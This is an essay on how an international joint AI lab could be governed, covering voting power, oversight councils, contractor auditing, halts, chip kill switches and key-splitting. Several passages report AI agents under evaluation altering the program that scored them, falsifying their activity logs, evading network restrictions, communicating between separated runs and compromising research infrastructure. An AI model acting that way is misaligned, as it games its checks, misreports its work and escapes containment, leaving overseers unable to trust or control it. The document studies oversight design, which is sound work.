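A member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its influence. The political scientist Autumn Lockwood Payton distinguishes the votes a state receives from its voting power, or its ability to control outcomes. Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two members can pass it and none can pass it alone, so the member with 2 votes has as much voting power as either of the others.

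Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power in 1954. Their measure assumes that members announce their support for a proposal one at a time, in random order. In each order, one member's support gives the proposal enough votes to pass. A member's power is the share of all possible orders in which its support does this.

On ordinary matters in MacAskill's plan, the US has 100% of the power with 52% of the votes, because its vote always makes the difference. The other members have none, however many shares they buy. If the US meets the vote threshold alone on major decisions but also needs the approval of five of the eight other founders, it makes the difference only when at least five of them announce their support before it does. It comes sixth or later in four ninths of the possible orders, so it has 44% of the power, and each of the other founders has about 7%.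 If the founders' approval weren't required, as it isn't in the draft treaty, the US would again have 100%.

These figures assume that the nine governments make up their minds independently. Alliances change the result considerably.

| How the founders vote on major decisions | Power of the US | Power of its four intelligence partners | Power of the four chip-industry countries |
|---|---|---|---|
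| All independently | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| The intelligence partners always follow the US | 80%, including its partners | Counted with the US | 20% |
| The chip-industry countries always vote together | 47% | 7% | 47% |

If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany always voted together, they would have as much power over major decisions as the US, which supports MacAskill's advice that the smaller democracies form a coalition. If those four voted separately while Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand followed the US, the US would need to persuade only one of the four.

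China could buy a large stake and gain no power. Suppose it bought the entire 23%, the shares for countries in good standing carried no votes, and the eight smaller founders had equal stakes. China would hold 23 of 90 votes, or 26%, and the eight smaller founders would together hold 15. A major decision would need 60 votes, and the US and any five of the smaller founders would have just over 61. If fewer than five of the smaller founders agreed, the proposal would fail because it lacked the founders' approval, so China's vote could never change the result. China might still invest for the profits, but the stake would not reassure it if it feared what the lab might do.

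The allies would have much more influence over ordinary matters if the US held slightly less than half of the votes. If the shares were like ITER's, with 46% for the US and 9% for each of six allies, the US would need one ally to win a simple majority, and the allies could defeat it only if all six agreed. The US would still have 71% of the voting power. A US government that trusted its allies might accept this, because it could win by persuading any one of them.

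How votes are divided also affects whether members obey the lab's rules. Forethought's survey associates weighted voting with lower compliance and unanimity with higher compliance. A development bank can tolerate some reluctant members, but a joint lab depends on every member to stop its own companies from doing frontier training. A government that was always outvoted would have less reason to enforce that ban.

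### One state, one vote

Under equal voting, any five of the nine founders could pass a proposal, and no country, including the US, could veto it. Each would have one ninth (11%) of the voting power, although the US has more than 60 times as many people as New Zealand.

The imbalance would be greater in a lab open to the whole world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) estimates that about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US. The division of votes would also depend on how the lab counted countries. The EU would have 27 votes if its members joined separately and one if they joined together.

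Powerful states have accepted equal votes mainly in organisations that could not force them to do much. Forethought's survey gives the example of the UN General Assembly, where powerful states expected to lose votes and so made sure that resolutions would not be binding. Western countries also accepted equal votes in the GATT trade agreement, partly because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and members could easily withdraw. A lab with exclusive rights would bind its members on a matter they care about much more, and members that left would lose access to its work. The US would almost certainly refuse to join a lab with equal votes. China would have more potential allies in a worldwide lab than among the nine founders, but like the US it would have no veto, and it would probably refuse too.

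Dividing members into groups can protect countries with a special interest without giving them extra votes. The International Seabed Authority's governing council includes four of the largest consumers of seabed minerals, four of the largest investors in deep-sea mining, four exporters of the minerals and 24 developing countries. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the council, and a majority within any of the groups can block it. A joint lab could give separate groups to countries that supply chips, countries that provide most of the money and countries that mainly use the models. But this arrangement did not persuade the US to join the Authority, and a group of chip suppliers could use its veto to demand better prices for its members' companies.

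### A council of the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would begin with two voting members, the US and China. It would halt frontier development instead of founding a lab, but someone would still have to oversee the halt and decide when to end it. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates the restrictions. Other countries could sign the agreement, and those with great power or special leverage over AI development might later join the council.

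Neither the US nor China could be outvoted on the council. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan because a permanent majority could overrule Moscow, and this arrangement would remove that objection. Every country outside the council would have to accept its decisions without a vote. The drafters kept the council small because each extra member makes the rules harder to change.

Deadlock would have different effects in a halt and in a lab. If the US and China could not agree to end a halt, frontier development would stay banned, which is the outcome MIRI considers safest. But as training methods improved, the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit increasingly capable models, so either government could weaken the ban by refusing to lower the limit. The agreement's restrictions on research are meant to slow that progress, but they would also depend on the two governments' cooperation.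 In a lab, deadlock over whether to shut down a dangerous system would be even worse, so the lab would need a rule that let either government shut the system down.

The drafters argue that each country should join because it needs the other. They estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Beijing would find equal vetoes easier to accept than an American majority. But the US would give up its technological lead, and the drafters acknowledge that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in 2025 to agree to a halt. Whether both governments come to fear superintelligence more than each other therefore matters more to the council's plausibility than its voting rules do.

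### A minority with an off switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal aimed mainly at European governments, is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which countries that had recently been at war put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952. A new international organisation would concentrate most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few monitored facilities and do frontier development there. Its executive could act quickly without asking governments about each decision. Member governments would appoint its leaders for fixed terms and supervise them, and a parliament could dismiss them.

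Member governments could also stop the work without the executive's consent. The strategy's illustrative threshold would let about 30% of members, or any three in a group of nine, switch off computing facilities remotely. No country could veto a shutdown, so other members could shut down data centres in the US and China even if both countries objected. The low threshold would make it hard for a powerful country to protect a dangerous project by winning over most of the others. It would also let a small group shut down a safe project to extract concessions.

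The strategy allows for a much higher threshold, possibly more than half of the members, which would produce nearly the opposite arrangement. If the threshold were five of nine members, a government that wanted to keep its project running would need only four allies. The strategy doesn't specify whether countries would have equal votes in other decisions, so it is impossible to tell who would win most of those votes.

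Penalties would have their own voting thresholds. A small share of the members could restrict a violator's access to the most advanced models, while cutting its general computing power would take broader agreement. This protects members from severe punishment by a few rivals, but a country with many allies could commit serious violations and escape the heaviest penalties.

The US would probably refuse, since it has much more computing power than anyone else and would be letting a minority of foreign governments shut its computing off. China would gain some control over American facilities, and a proposed quota system could raise its share of computing power by taking population into account, but it would have to accept the same control over its own facilities. Under the strategy, European states would press reluctant countries to join, warning early that they might respond to uncontrolled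 AGI development with trade restrictions at first and possibly missile strikes on data centres later. These threats could start the war the organisation is meant to prevent, and even the strategy's proponent is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

| Voting rule | Who could block a decision | Who could lose a vote | Would the US join? | Would China join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
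| MacAskill's plan, ordinary matters | The US | Everyone except the US | Plausibly | Perhaps for profits, but without influence |
| MacAskill's plan, major matters with founders' approval | The US, or any four founders | Up to three founders, and later members | Plausibly, if it wants its allies' support | Perhaps for profits, with little influence |
| MIRI's council | The US or China | Every country outside the council | Only if it greatly fears superintelligence | Only if it greatly fears superintelligence |
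| Coal-and-steel model | About 30% of members could stop the work | Every member | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| One state, one vote | Half of the members or more | Every member | Almost certainly not | Unlikely |

### How strongly a country cares

None of these rules accounts for how much a decision matters to each member. Posner and Sykes argue that quadratic voting could in theory do so. Members buy votes on each question, and the price is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1 and ten cost 100. A country that cares a lot can outvote several that care only slightly, but the rising price discourages it from buying enough votes to win every decision.

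If members of a joint lab could buy votes with money, the richest would have an advantage, and they might pay almost any price to control superintelligence. The lab could instead give each member 100 points a year to use on votes. Under quadratic voting, the number of points needed is the square of the number of votes cast on a question, so a country could cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four. But a country might use up its points on data centre contracts and have none left when the managers proposed a dangerous training run. Posner and Sykes concede that quadratic voting may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt.

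### Changing the shares later

MacAskill and Hadshar want weighted votes with fixed shares, because a government could otherwise gain votes by increasing whatever the formula measures. They are particularly concerned about population, since a country might be able to create large numbers of digital citizens after AGI. If votes followed population, a country with 10% of the members' combined population would have 64% of the votes after doubling its numbers four times while the others stayed the same size. Intelsat's formula, which Forethought describes as based on use of the system, would carry a similar risk in an AI lab, because a member could gain votes by running more AI.

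Fixed shares can become unfair too, as MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge. They can also be hard to correct, as at the International Monetary Fund, where the countries with too many votes can block a change. A joint lab could review its shares on set dates and limit how much any country's share could rise at each review. A government that expected its power to grow would still prefer to settle the shares later, while one that expected to fall behind would want to settle them early.

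MacAskill has proposed delaying part of this bargaining until the world is close to an intelligence explosion. An expert panel, guided by technical and economic measures, would decide when AI had crossed a threshold. The US would then pause frontier development for a month and hold an international convention to draft treaties on AI and the other problems that very rapid progress would create. Countries that also paused and refrained from aggression, such as stealing model weights, could send delegates.

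In a survey of voting structures, the researcher Rose Hadshar tentatively concludes that weighted voting is feasible among Western allies. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes, and most opposition to weighted voting has come from developing countries. Hadshar notes that governments may accept small voting shares only in banks, or only where members contribute a lot of money. The founders of a joint lab would probably contribute a lot, but they would be giving up control over something much more important than loans.

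The convention would not by itself give other countries equal influence. Their delegates could offer advice, but MacAskill expects the US would still make the final decisions. MacAskill compares this to the United Nations Charter, saying that American officials wrote almost all of it. The US might also ignore the treaties later, once AI had made it much stronger. MacAskill therefore wants the threshold to come early enough that other countries can still bargain by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment.

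A one-month convention would leave very little time to agree on a division of votes. The coal and steel treaty took about eleven months from the first public proposal to signature, and Intelsat's founders needed two years. MacAskill says the convention could run longer, but the US could safely extend its pause only while its lead lasted. Governments would therefore need to negotiate drafts beforehand, including the vote shares they would accept.

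## Who should run the lab from day to day?

A council of member states can decide whether to start a large training run, but it can't supervise the thousands of smaller choices that follow. Someone has to hire researchers, divide up the computers, choose the tests and notice when an experiment goes wrong. Published designs give little detail about who would do this. MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, has a board of governors at the top and one or more AI companies doing the work. It has no director or auditors, and no procedure for replacing a company. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage's list of open choices includes how a "CERN for AI" would make decisions, both big and small.

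### The layers between governments and researchers

A joint lab would need at least five groups with separate tasks. They could divide the work like this:

| Group | What it decides | Who appoints and removes its head | What it must refer upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political council | Frontier runs, deployment, release of weights, the budget | Members elect a chair; each government sends its own delegate | Treaty amendments, to the governments |
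| Director | Staff, use of the computers, the research plan within the council's limits | The council, by a supermajority | Anything outside those limits |
| Technical experts | Which tests a system must pass, and whether the evidence is good enough | The council, from outside the lab, for fixed terms | Disagreements, with both opinions attached |
| Safety staff | Whether work stays within the limits, and short halts | The council, by a supermajority | Every halt and every overruled warning |
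| Builders | Methods, code and small experiments | The director or the contractor | Security breaches and unexpected abilities |

The head of safety should not report to the director. Members will judge the director partly by how fast the lab advances. If the director could dismiss the head of safety, the director could end a safety halt by replacing the person who ordered it.

The largest member could do the same through the council. MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include appointing a director or a head of safety, so both appointments would need only a simple majority of votes, and the US could hire and fire these officials on its own. CERN, by contrast, needs two thirds of its Council to appoint its Director-General. If the joint lab treated both appointments as major decisions, the other founders would have a say, but any four of the nine could then protect a bad director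 from dismissal. Fixed terms would limit the damage. A deputy chosen in advance could take over if the members failed to agree on a successor.

A council that votes only on releases will see most projects only when they are nearly finished. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper about who has the power to stop AI work, point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. They would let an independent supervisor halt three kinds of action: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. The joint lab could refer the same three kinds of action to the council, because the members can define them before any dispute arises.

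Minor incidents are harder to define in advance. Builders have an interest in calling an incident minor, so the safety staff should classify incidents and the outside experts should recheck a sample. Before each council vote, the experts could also review a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A joint lab could adapt the safety features that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes for a project run by the US government.

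### Employing researchers or hiring a company

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a single worldwide lab, MAGIC, which would choose its own researchers. It would consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, and would try to represent many countries. Researchers would work in separate compartments, and the lab would monitor their private lives for signs of trouble. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison, and non-compete clauses would bar former researchers from similar projects.

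These conditions might put off the people the lab most needs, though Hausenloy and colleagues expect exclusive access to the most advanced research to attract them anyway. That is plausible if the ban on frontier training elsewhere works, because researchers who want to do this work would have no other legal employer in the member states. But building a team from nothing would take time, and in the meantime the lab's exclusive rights would block frontier work elsewhere while the lab did little of its own.

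MacAskill would avoid this delay by contracting a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose teams already work together. The lab would own the resulting models and other intellectual property, and passing any of it to a company would be a major decision. The contractor would have no vote, unlike Comsat, which managed Intelsat and voted on its governing committee.

Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that seven European countries have launched a non-profit research lab with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027 and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. The lab has no monopoly, so its members can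 go back to those providers if it performs badly. Members of a lab with exclusive rights would not have that option, so they would need much more control over whoever did the work.

### Why a contractor is hard to supervise

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but knows more and has somewhat different interests. The joint lab's contractor would know which tests it had tried and abandoned, and how close a model had come to failing. It would also want to finish on time and keep the contract.

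Suppose the company earns a $1 billion bonus for delivering a model on schedule, and the auditors have a 20% chance of discovering a fault that it hides. Hiding the fault pays unless the penalty is more than $5 billion. If better auditors raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty of just over $1.25 billion would be enough to make hiding it unprofitable. The lab could also pay the company for reporting faults, or drop the bonus.

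Good auditors may be scarce, though, because the people best able to judge the contractor's work could be its own staff. Exclusive rights would make the shortage worse every year. Today a researcher at one frontier company can often tell whether a rival's claims are credible, but after a few years of monopoly nobody outside the lab would have trained a frontier model. The lab would therefore have to maintain a second group of experts who have some experience training large models and enough computers to repeat the contractor's most important tests.

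MacAskill's plan also allows for hiring two companies. Each could check the other's work and would have a reason to report the other's mistakes. But they might also race for the next contract, which would recreate, inside the lab, the competition that exclusive rights were meant to end.

### Auditors and access

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome these commitments but think they leave out most of what makes bank supervision work. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay. It can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can see, no AI company has said who outside the company can stop anything.

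In a joint lab, the council could pay the auditors directly. The auditors would also need their own managers and technical staff. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a warning against doing without such separation. Boeing inspected the plane itself with the regulator's consent, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

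The contract should state that auditors may see model weights, training records, unreleased models, abandoned tests and incident reports. Auditors also need records that neither the company nor its AI can alter. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating changed the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. An auditor who relied on those logs would have reached the wrong conclusion even if OpenAI's staff had been honest.

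*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require separate audits of models, information security and governance practices. A model could pass every safety test even if a poorly protected server let someone steal its weights, or if managers routinely overruled warnings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing and a possible international oversight body.

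Even well-paid auditors would depend on the builders for explanations, and many would have worked for the contractor or hope to do so later. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before anyone moves between the auditor and the contractor. They accept that such rules can make the dependence smaller and more visible but can't end it. A long cooling-off period would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

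### Replacing the contractor

Firing the company is the members' strongest penalty, and the company will know if they can't risk using it. The lab's ownership of the models would help, because a successor could start from the existing weights. But weights don't include the knowledge of the people who trained them, such as which settings cause a run to fail.

MAGIC's non-compete clauses would make a contractor harder to replace if they covered its staff, because the successor would need to hire some of those people. The lab could instead bar staff from working outside the project but let them move freely between contractors within it. It could also own the computers and keep a complete copy of the code. A second company could regularly practise running the models so that the lab could switch contractors without losing months.

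Choosing a company is a major decision under MacAskill's plan. If replacing one is too, any four founders can block the removal of a contractor that has served them well. The treaty could instead make the contract expire every three years unless the members renewed it. Four founders could then remove a good contractor by refusing to renew, so the contract might continue for six months after a failed vote, with no new frontier runs in that time.

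### What pathogen laboratories can teach

In their 2025 paper on a joint lab's design, Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories as precedents for operating procedures and decision-making. These laboratories are designed for pathogens that cause life-threatening diseases with few or no vaccines or treatments. About 60 exist worldwide, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

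A joint AI lab could easily adopt some of the practices of BSL-4 laboratories. Staff at these laboratories follow written procedures and work behind several physical barriers, so one mistake shouldn't release a pathogen. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the BSL-4 laboratory in Wuhan divides its researchers into independent groups. A joint AI lab could use similar divisions to limit what any one employee could steal. It could also require an emergency plan before an experiment begins.

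The comparison with biological labs is weaker on how to choose precautions. Bickell explains in *Behind the Biohazard Sign* that a pathogen's risk group largely determines how it should be contained. A lab that orders a sample of Ebola virus knows roughly what it will receive and can prepare the right room. An AI lab creates the hazard itself, and may learn what a model can do only after training it. Risk groups are inexact even in biology, because some strains of a pathogen can be more dangerous than others. Experiments that modify a pathogen are more like AI training, because researchers can't be sure of the result.

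The forum post *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* quotes American biosafety guidance on the principle of "imposing safeguards more rigorous than needed" when data on a risk are insufficient. According to the post, it is unclear how this would apply to AI, because in biology it mostly means more protective suits, better ventilation and similar measures inside the laboratory. A joint lab could apply it by using the strictest containment when training any model larger than its predecessors, and relaxing the restrictions only after tests.

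OpenAI has at least once tightened security only after seeing signs of danger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how, on 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. The company then moved work on Astra to more secure research environments. The biosafety rule would have required that work to be done there from the start.

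Unlike pathogens, AI systems can also look for gaps in their containment. The agents that OpenAI was evaluating between May and July 2026 got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after the company rebuilt the service and erased the agents' message board, new agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. An AI lab therefore has to test its containment against the systems inside it, and repeat the tests as those systems improve.

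BSL-4 laboratories are a poor model for outside oversight. Global BioLabs (2023) found that only one of the 27 countries with such laboratories had comprehensive national laws on research that could also be used to make weapons. Governments were building more laboratories without strengthening oversight to match. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) calls for compulsory international reporting of laboratory accidents and voluntary assessments every two years. A joint lab's treaty could require the lab to report accidents to every member from its first day. Its assessments would have to be far more frequent, because several generations of models could appear in two years.

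### How much can happen between meetings

A council of ministers might meet four times a year. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. At the August ratio, a lab with 500 researchers would use about 98,000 agent-workdays between quarterly meetings, equivalent to more than nine months of work by the entire human staff.

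That figure measures how long agents run, and some of what they do is useless. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, overstates it by describing it as more than three days of "research output" per human day. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than such figures suggest, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate limit progress. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention. People also set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

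The share that agents can do alone is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for work that agents completed without help:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours for a person | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours for a person | 13% | 35% |

A council that met quarterly would have met only two or three times while the first of these rates doubled. A limit on unsupervised agents that seemed cautious in March could have been out of date by October.

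Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The lab's staff would therefore have good reason to hand over monitoring early, but people also rely on monitoring to learn that a run has gone wrong. The safety staff would still need other ways to catch what the agents missed, and a flaw shared by the monitoring and research agents could make both miss the same problem.

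### Limits, delegation and halts

The council can keep control at this pace if it makes most of its decisions in advance. It could set standing rules that cap the size of training runs, restrict the tools agents may use and ban certain experiments. The director would not need permission for anything within those rules. The caps should cover total computing power as well as single runs, because otherwise the director could split a forbidden run into several permitted ones.

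Standing limits also need expiry dates. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance tenfold every two years, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, then after six months a fixed limit allows the equivalent of a training run 1.8 times as large. A limit that the council failed to renew could tighten automatically, so that the members' delay would not give the builders more freedom.

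Some requests will fall just outside the limits and be too urgent to wait for the council's next meeting. The director could approve those that the lab can easily reverse, such as buying more computers or extending a test by a week. Each approval would go to the council within days and lapse after 30 days unless the members confirmed it. The director should never be able to approve irreversible steps this way, such as releasing weights, however long the council takes.

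Emergencies require someone who can act within minutes. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line, and managers may not punish them for it. Any researcher in a joint lab could likewise call for a halt. A duty officer from the safety staff could then stop the run for 48 hours, which would give two member governments time to agree on a two-week pause. A system that acted too fast for the duty officer to stop would need automatic shutdown rules in place before it ran. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider running such a system an irreversible decision that should require two people's approval.

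A halt must also cover how the freed computing power is used. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. When it restricted Astra in August, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers shifted about 85% of the lost use to other models, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. If a joint lab halted work on only the dangerous model, its builders could continue similar work on another.

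People with the power to halt work may hesitate to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that someone can review those too. They also want any stop mechanism that has never been used to be tested under independent observation.

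### The decision register

*Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) sets out how to record such decisions. Each important decision would get an entry before anyone acted on it, covering five matters:

- who provided the evidence;
- who objected beforehand, and on what grounds;
- who made the decision;
- whether it was still possible to stop or reverse it;
- what happened afterwards.

The independent supervisor would read everything. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker but not those who objected, so that junior staff could speak up safely. If someone overruled a warning and a serious problem followed, reviewers would check whether that person had answered the warning in writing. They would judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, because judging it in hindsight would teach managers to choose whatever was easiest to defend.

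The register would also cover AI agents, which can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved to another job. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose required, and an expiry date. A separate system would record what each agent did.

In a joint lab, the register would have to include the council. If six governments approved a run over the safety staff's objection, the register should list their representatives as the decision-makers. Otherwise the director would be blamed for the council's decision. Governments might resist publishing their votes, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a record's contents to be secret as long as its existence is disclosed.

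Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in seeing its measures adopted. They don't claim that theory proves the measures will work. A register can fail if staff complete it after the decision and ignoring it has no consequences.

### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want every lab to publish two numbers for each new generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it decided in advance. The review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

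The numbers are meant to show "review debt", which builds up when a lab trains or deploys the next model before anyone has properly assessed important problems in the last one. They don't measure safety, and a review that takes less time than training may still be inadequate. The lab would announce in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

Suppose a lab builds a model every 60 days and one team needs 90 days to check each. After 360 days, the lab has built six models and the team has checked three. A second team would reduce the backlog, but the lab would still finish each new model 30 days before the check of the previous one was done. If the lab had to wait for each review to end before starting the next model, it would produce one every 150 days. The members could shorten that by speeding up the review, as long as they kept the hardest questions in it.

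A lab could easily manipulate either clock, by starting the first one late or defining the review very narrowly, so the supervisor should keep both clocks and hold the original records. A review can also finish on time and be wrong. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. At the pace in the example, a lab would have built another model between May and July.

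For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish their numbers and rules, because a binding rule would put the first company to adopt it at a disadvantage. A joint lab with exclusive rights would have no competitors inside its member states, so its founders could make the rule binding from the start. But if a competitor outside those states were close behind, the founders would face the same pressure as the companies, and the council would have to decide how much unchecked work it would accept to stay ahead.

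## What would stop the host country or the lab's leaders from seizing control?

A government that holds the computers can ignore a vote. In MacAskill's plan, the US would host half of the joint lab's computing power. If the US lost a vote on deploying a model, it could send officials into the data centres and deploy the model anyway, and the other founders could only appeal to the treaty. The lab's director and senior engineers could defy the members more quietly, because they already have access to the machines.

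The plan, published by Forethought, includes four safeguards that might still work against someone who ignored the board. It spreads the data centres over several countries, gives every founder access to kill switches, splits the power to unlock the model weights, and rules out AI that is loyal to one country or person.

### Half of the computers

The draft treaty puts 50% of the lab's computing power in the US and 50% on the territory of one or more other founders. If the US seized its half, the others could keep running any model they had a copy of and could train a successor. The US would then have a competitor instead of a monopoly, so it would gain less from the seizure.

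Within the lab, the two sides would be evenly matched. At the rate cited earlier for improvements in training methods, losing half the chips would set either side back by only about seven months. But the US could also take over computers outside the lab, and it has far more of those than its allies do. Suppose the lab had 20 units of computing power, split evenly, and American companies had another 70. If the US government requisitioned everything on its territory, it would have 80 units, while the other founders would have ten plus the few their own companies owned.

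The draft's wording would also allow the whole second half to be in one country, such as Japan. Washington would then need to win over or intimidate only one government, and Japan could attempt a seizure of its own. If the eight smaller founders hosted equal shares, each would have about 6% of the total. None could do much alone, but they would have to coordinate eight sites to train a large model, and spies would have more sites to target. Each host would also need its own engineers who could run the machines, because Germany could do little with a data centre that only the American contractor knows how to operate.

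### Kill switches and vetoes

Leaders of all nine founding members would have access to the kill switches. MacAskill doesn't say whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, each founder would have a veto over everything the lab did, regardless of the voting rule. The US could win an ordinary vote with its 52%, and New Zealand, with perhaps 2% of the votes or less, could then switch off the data centres. New Zealand would rarely need to do so, because the threat alone could win it a better price or a contract for a local company.

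Suppose each founder has an independent 5% chance per year of using its switch in a dispute. If one founder can act alone, the lab has a 37% chance of at least one shutdown each year. If two must agree, the chance falls to about 7%, and if three must agree, to less than 1%.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see some value in letting rival states disable each other's AI chips. They don't expect states to use this veto regularly, but it would give states that were falling behind a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology. One method they discuss is a licence that governments must keep renewing, without which the chips stop. Unlike a shutdown signal, this would still work if a host cut its data centres off from the outside world, because the chips would stop receiving renewals.

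The number of founders that must sign each renewal determines how much power each of them has:

| Signatures needed to renew | Who could stop the chips by refusing | Partners the US would need to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only all nine together | None |
| 5 | Any five founders | Four |
| 7 | Any three founders | Six |
| 9 | Any one founder | All eight |

Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. That would protect members from a hostile shutdown, but the US could keep a seized data centre running by signing the licence itself. If everyone had to sign, any one member could threaten to halt the system by refusing. Requiring seven signatures would avoid both problems, since the US would need six partners to keep a seized data centre running and no two founders could shut the lab down.

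The switch would have to be inside the chip, because a host could rewire anything outside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and stops it when the licence runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would equal 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, so they would need little space. But the switch would work only on chips that contained it, so if the US could copy the model weights onto ordinary chips owned by American companies, the other founders could no longer stop the US from running the model.

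MacAskill thinks the US might refuse to accept kill switches. A footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* describes a milder option, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would prevent any one founder from shutting down the whole lab over a contract dispute. But destroying chips would weaken the US only if other founders owned some of those on American soil. If each founder owned only the chips on its own territory and the others destroyed theirs, the US half would be the only one still working.

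Every member would also worry that another had a secret way to trigger or disable the switches. Governments and chipmakers already argue about much weaker controls. According to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), Beijing summoned Nvidia over American plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches. A US bill on chip location, quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, specifies that it does not require one.

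Aarne and Petrie suggest having rival blocs each supply a security processor, so that a device works only if both processors agree. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but they would almost certainly miss the sabotage if it affected only one device.

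### Splitting the key

MacAskill's plan would encrypt the model weights so that nobody could use them without a key, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. He suggests in the footnotes using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides the key into shares. A set number of shares recovers the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random number, here 3, and uses the line 7 + 3*x*. It calculates modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Each member receives the value of the line at a different point.

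| Member | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

Two points determine a line. If A and B combine their shares, they see that the line moves from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. They then go back one step from A's share to *x* = 0 and get 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. B and C, or A and C, would get the same answer. A alone learns nothing about the secret, because for each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one line passes through A's point.

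With nine founders and a threshold of six, the lab would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine, and would use a number vastly larger than 11. It would encrypt the weights with an ordinary key and split only the key. Each founder would get one share regardless of its investment, so the US and its four intelligence partners would hold only five shares and could not unlock the weights by themselves. Because this limit is mathematical, it would hold even under the draft treaty, which omits the founders' separate approval. However, if four founders lost or destroyed their shares, nobody could ever unlock the weights.

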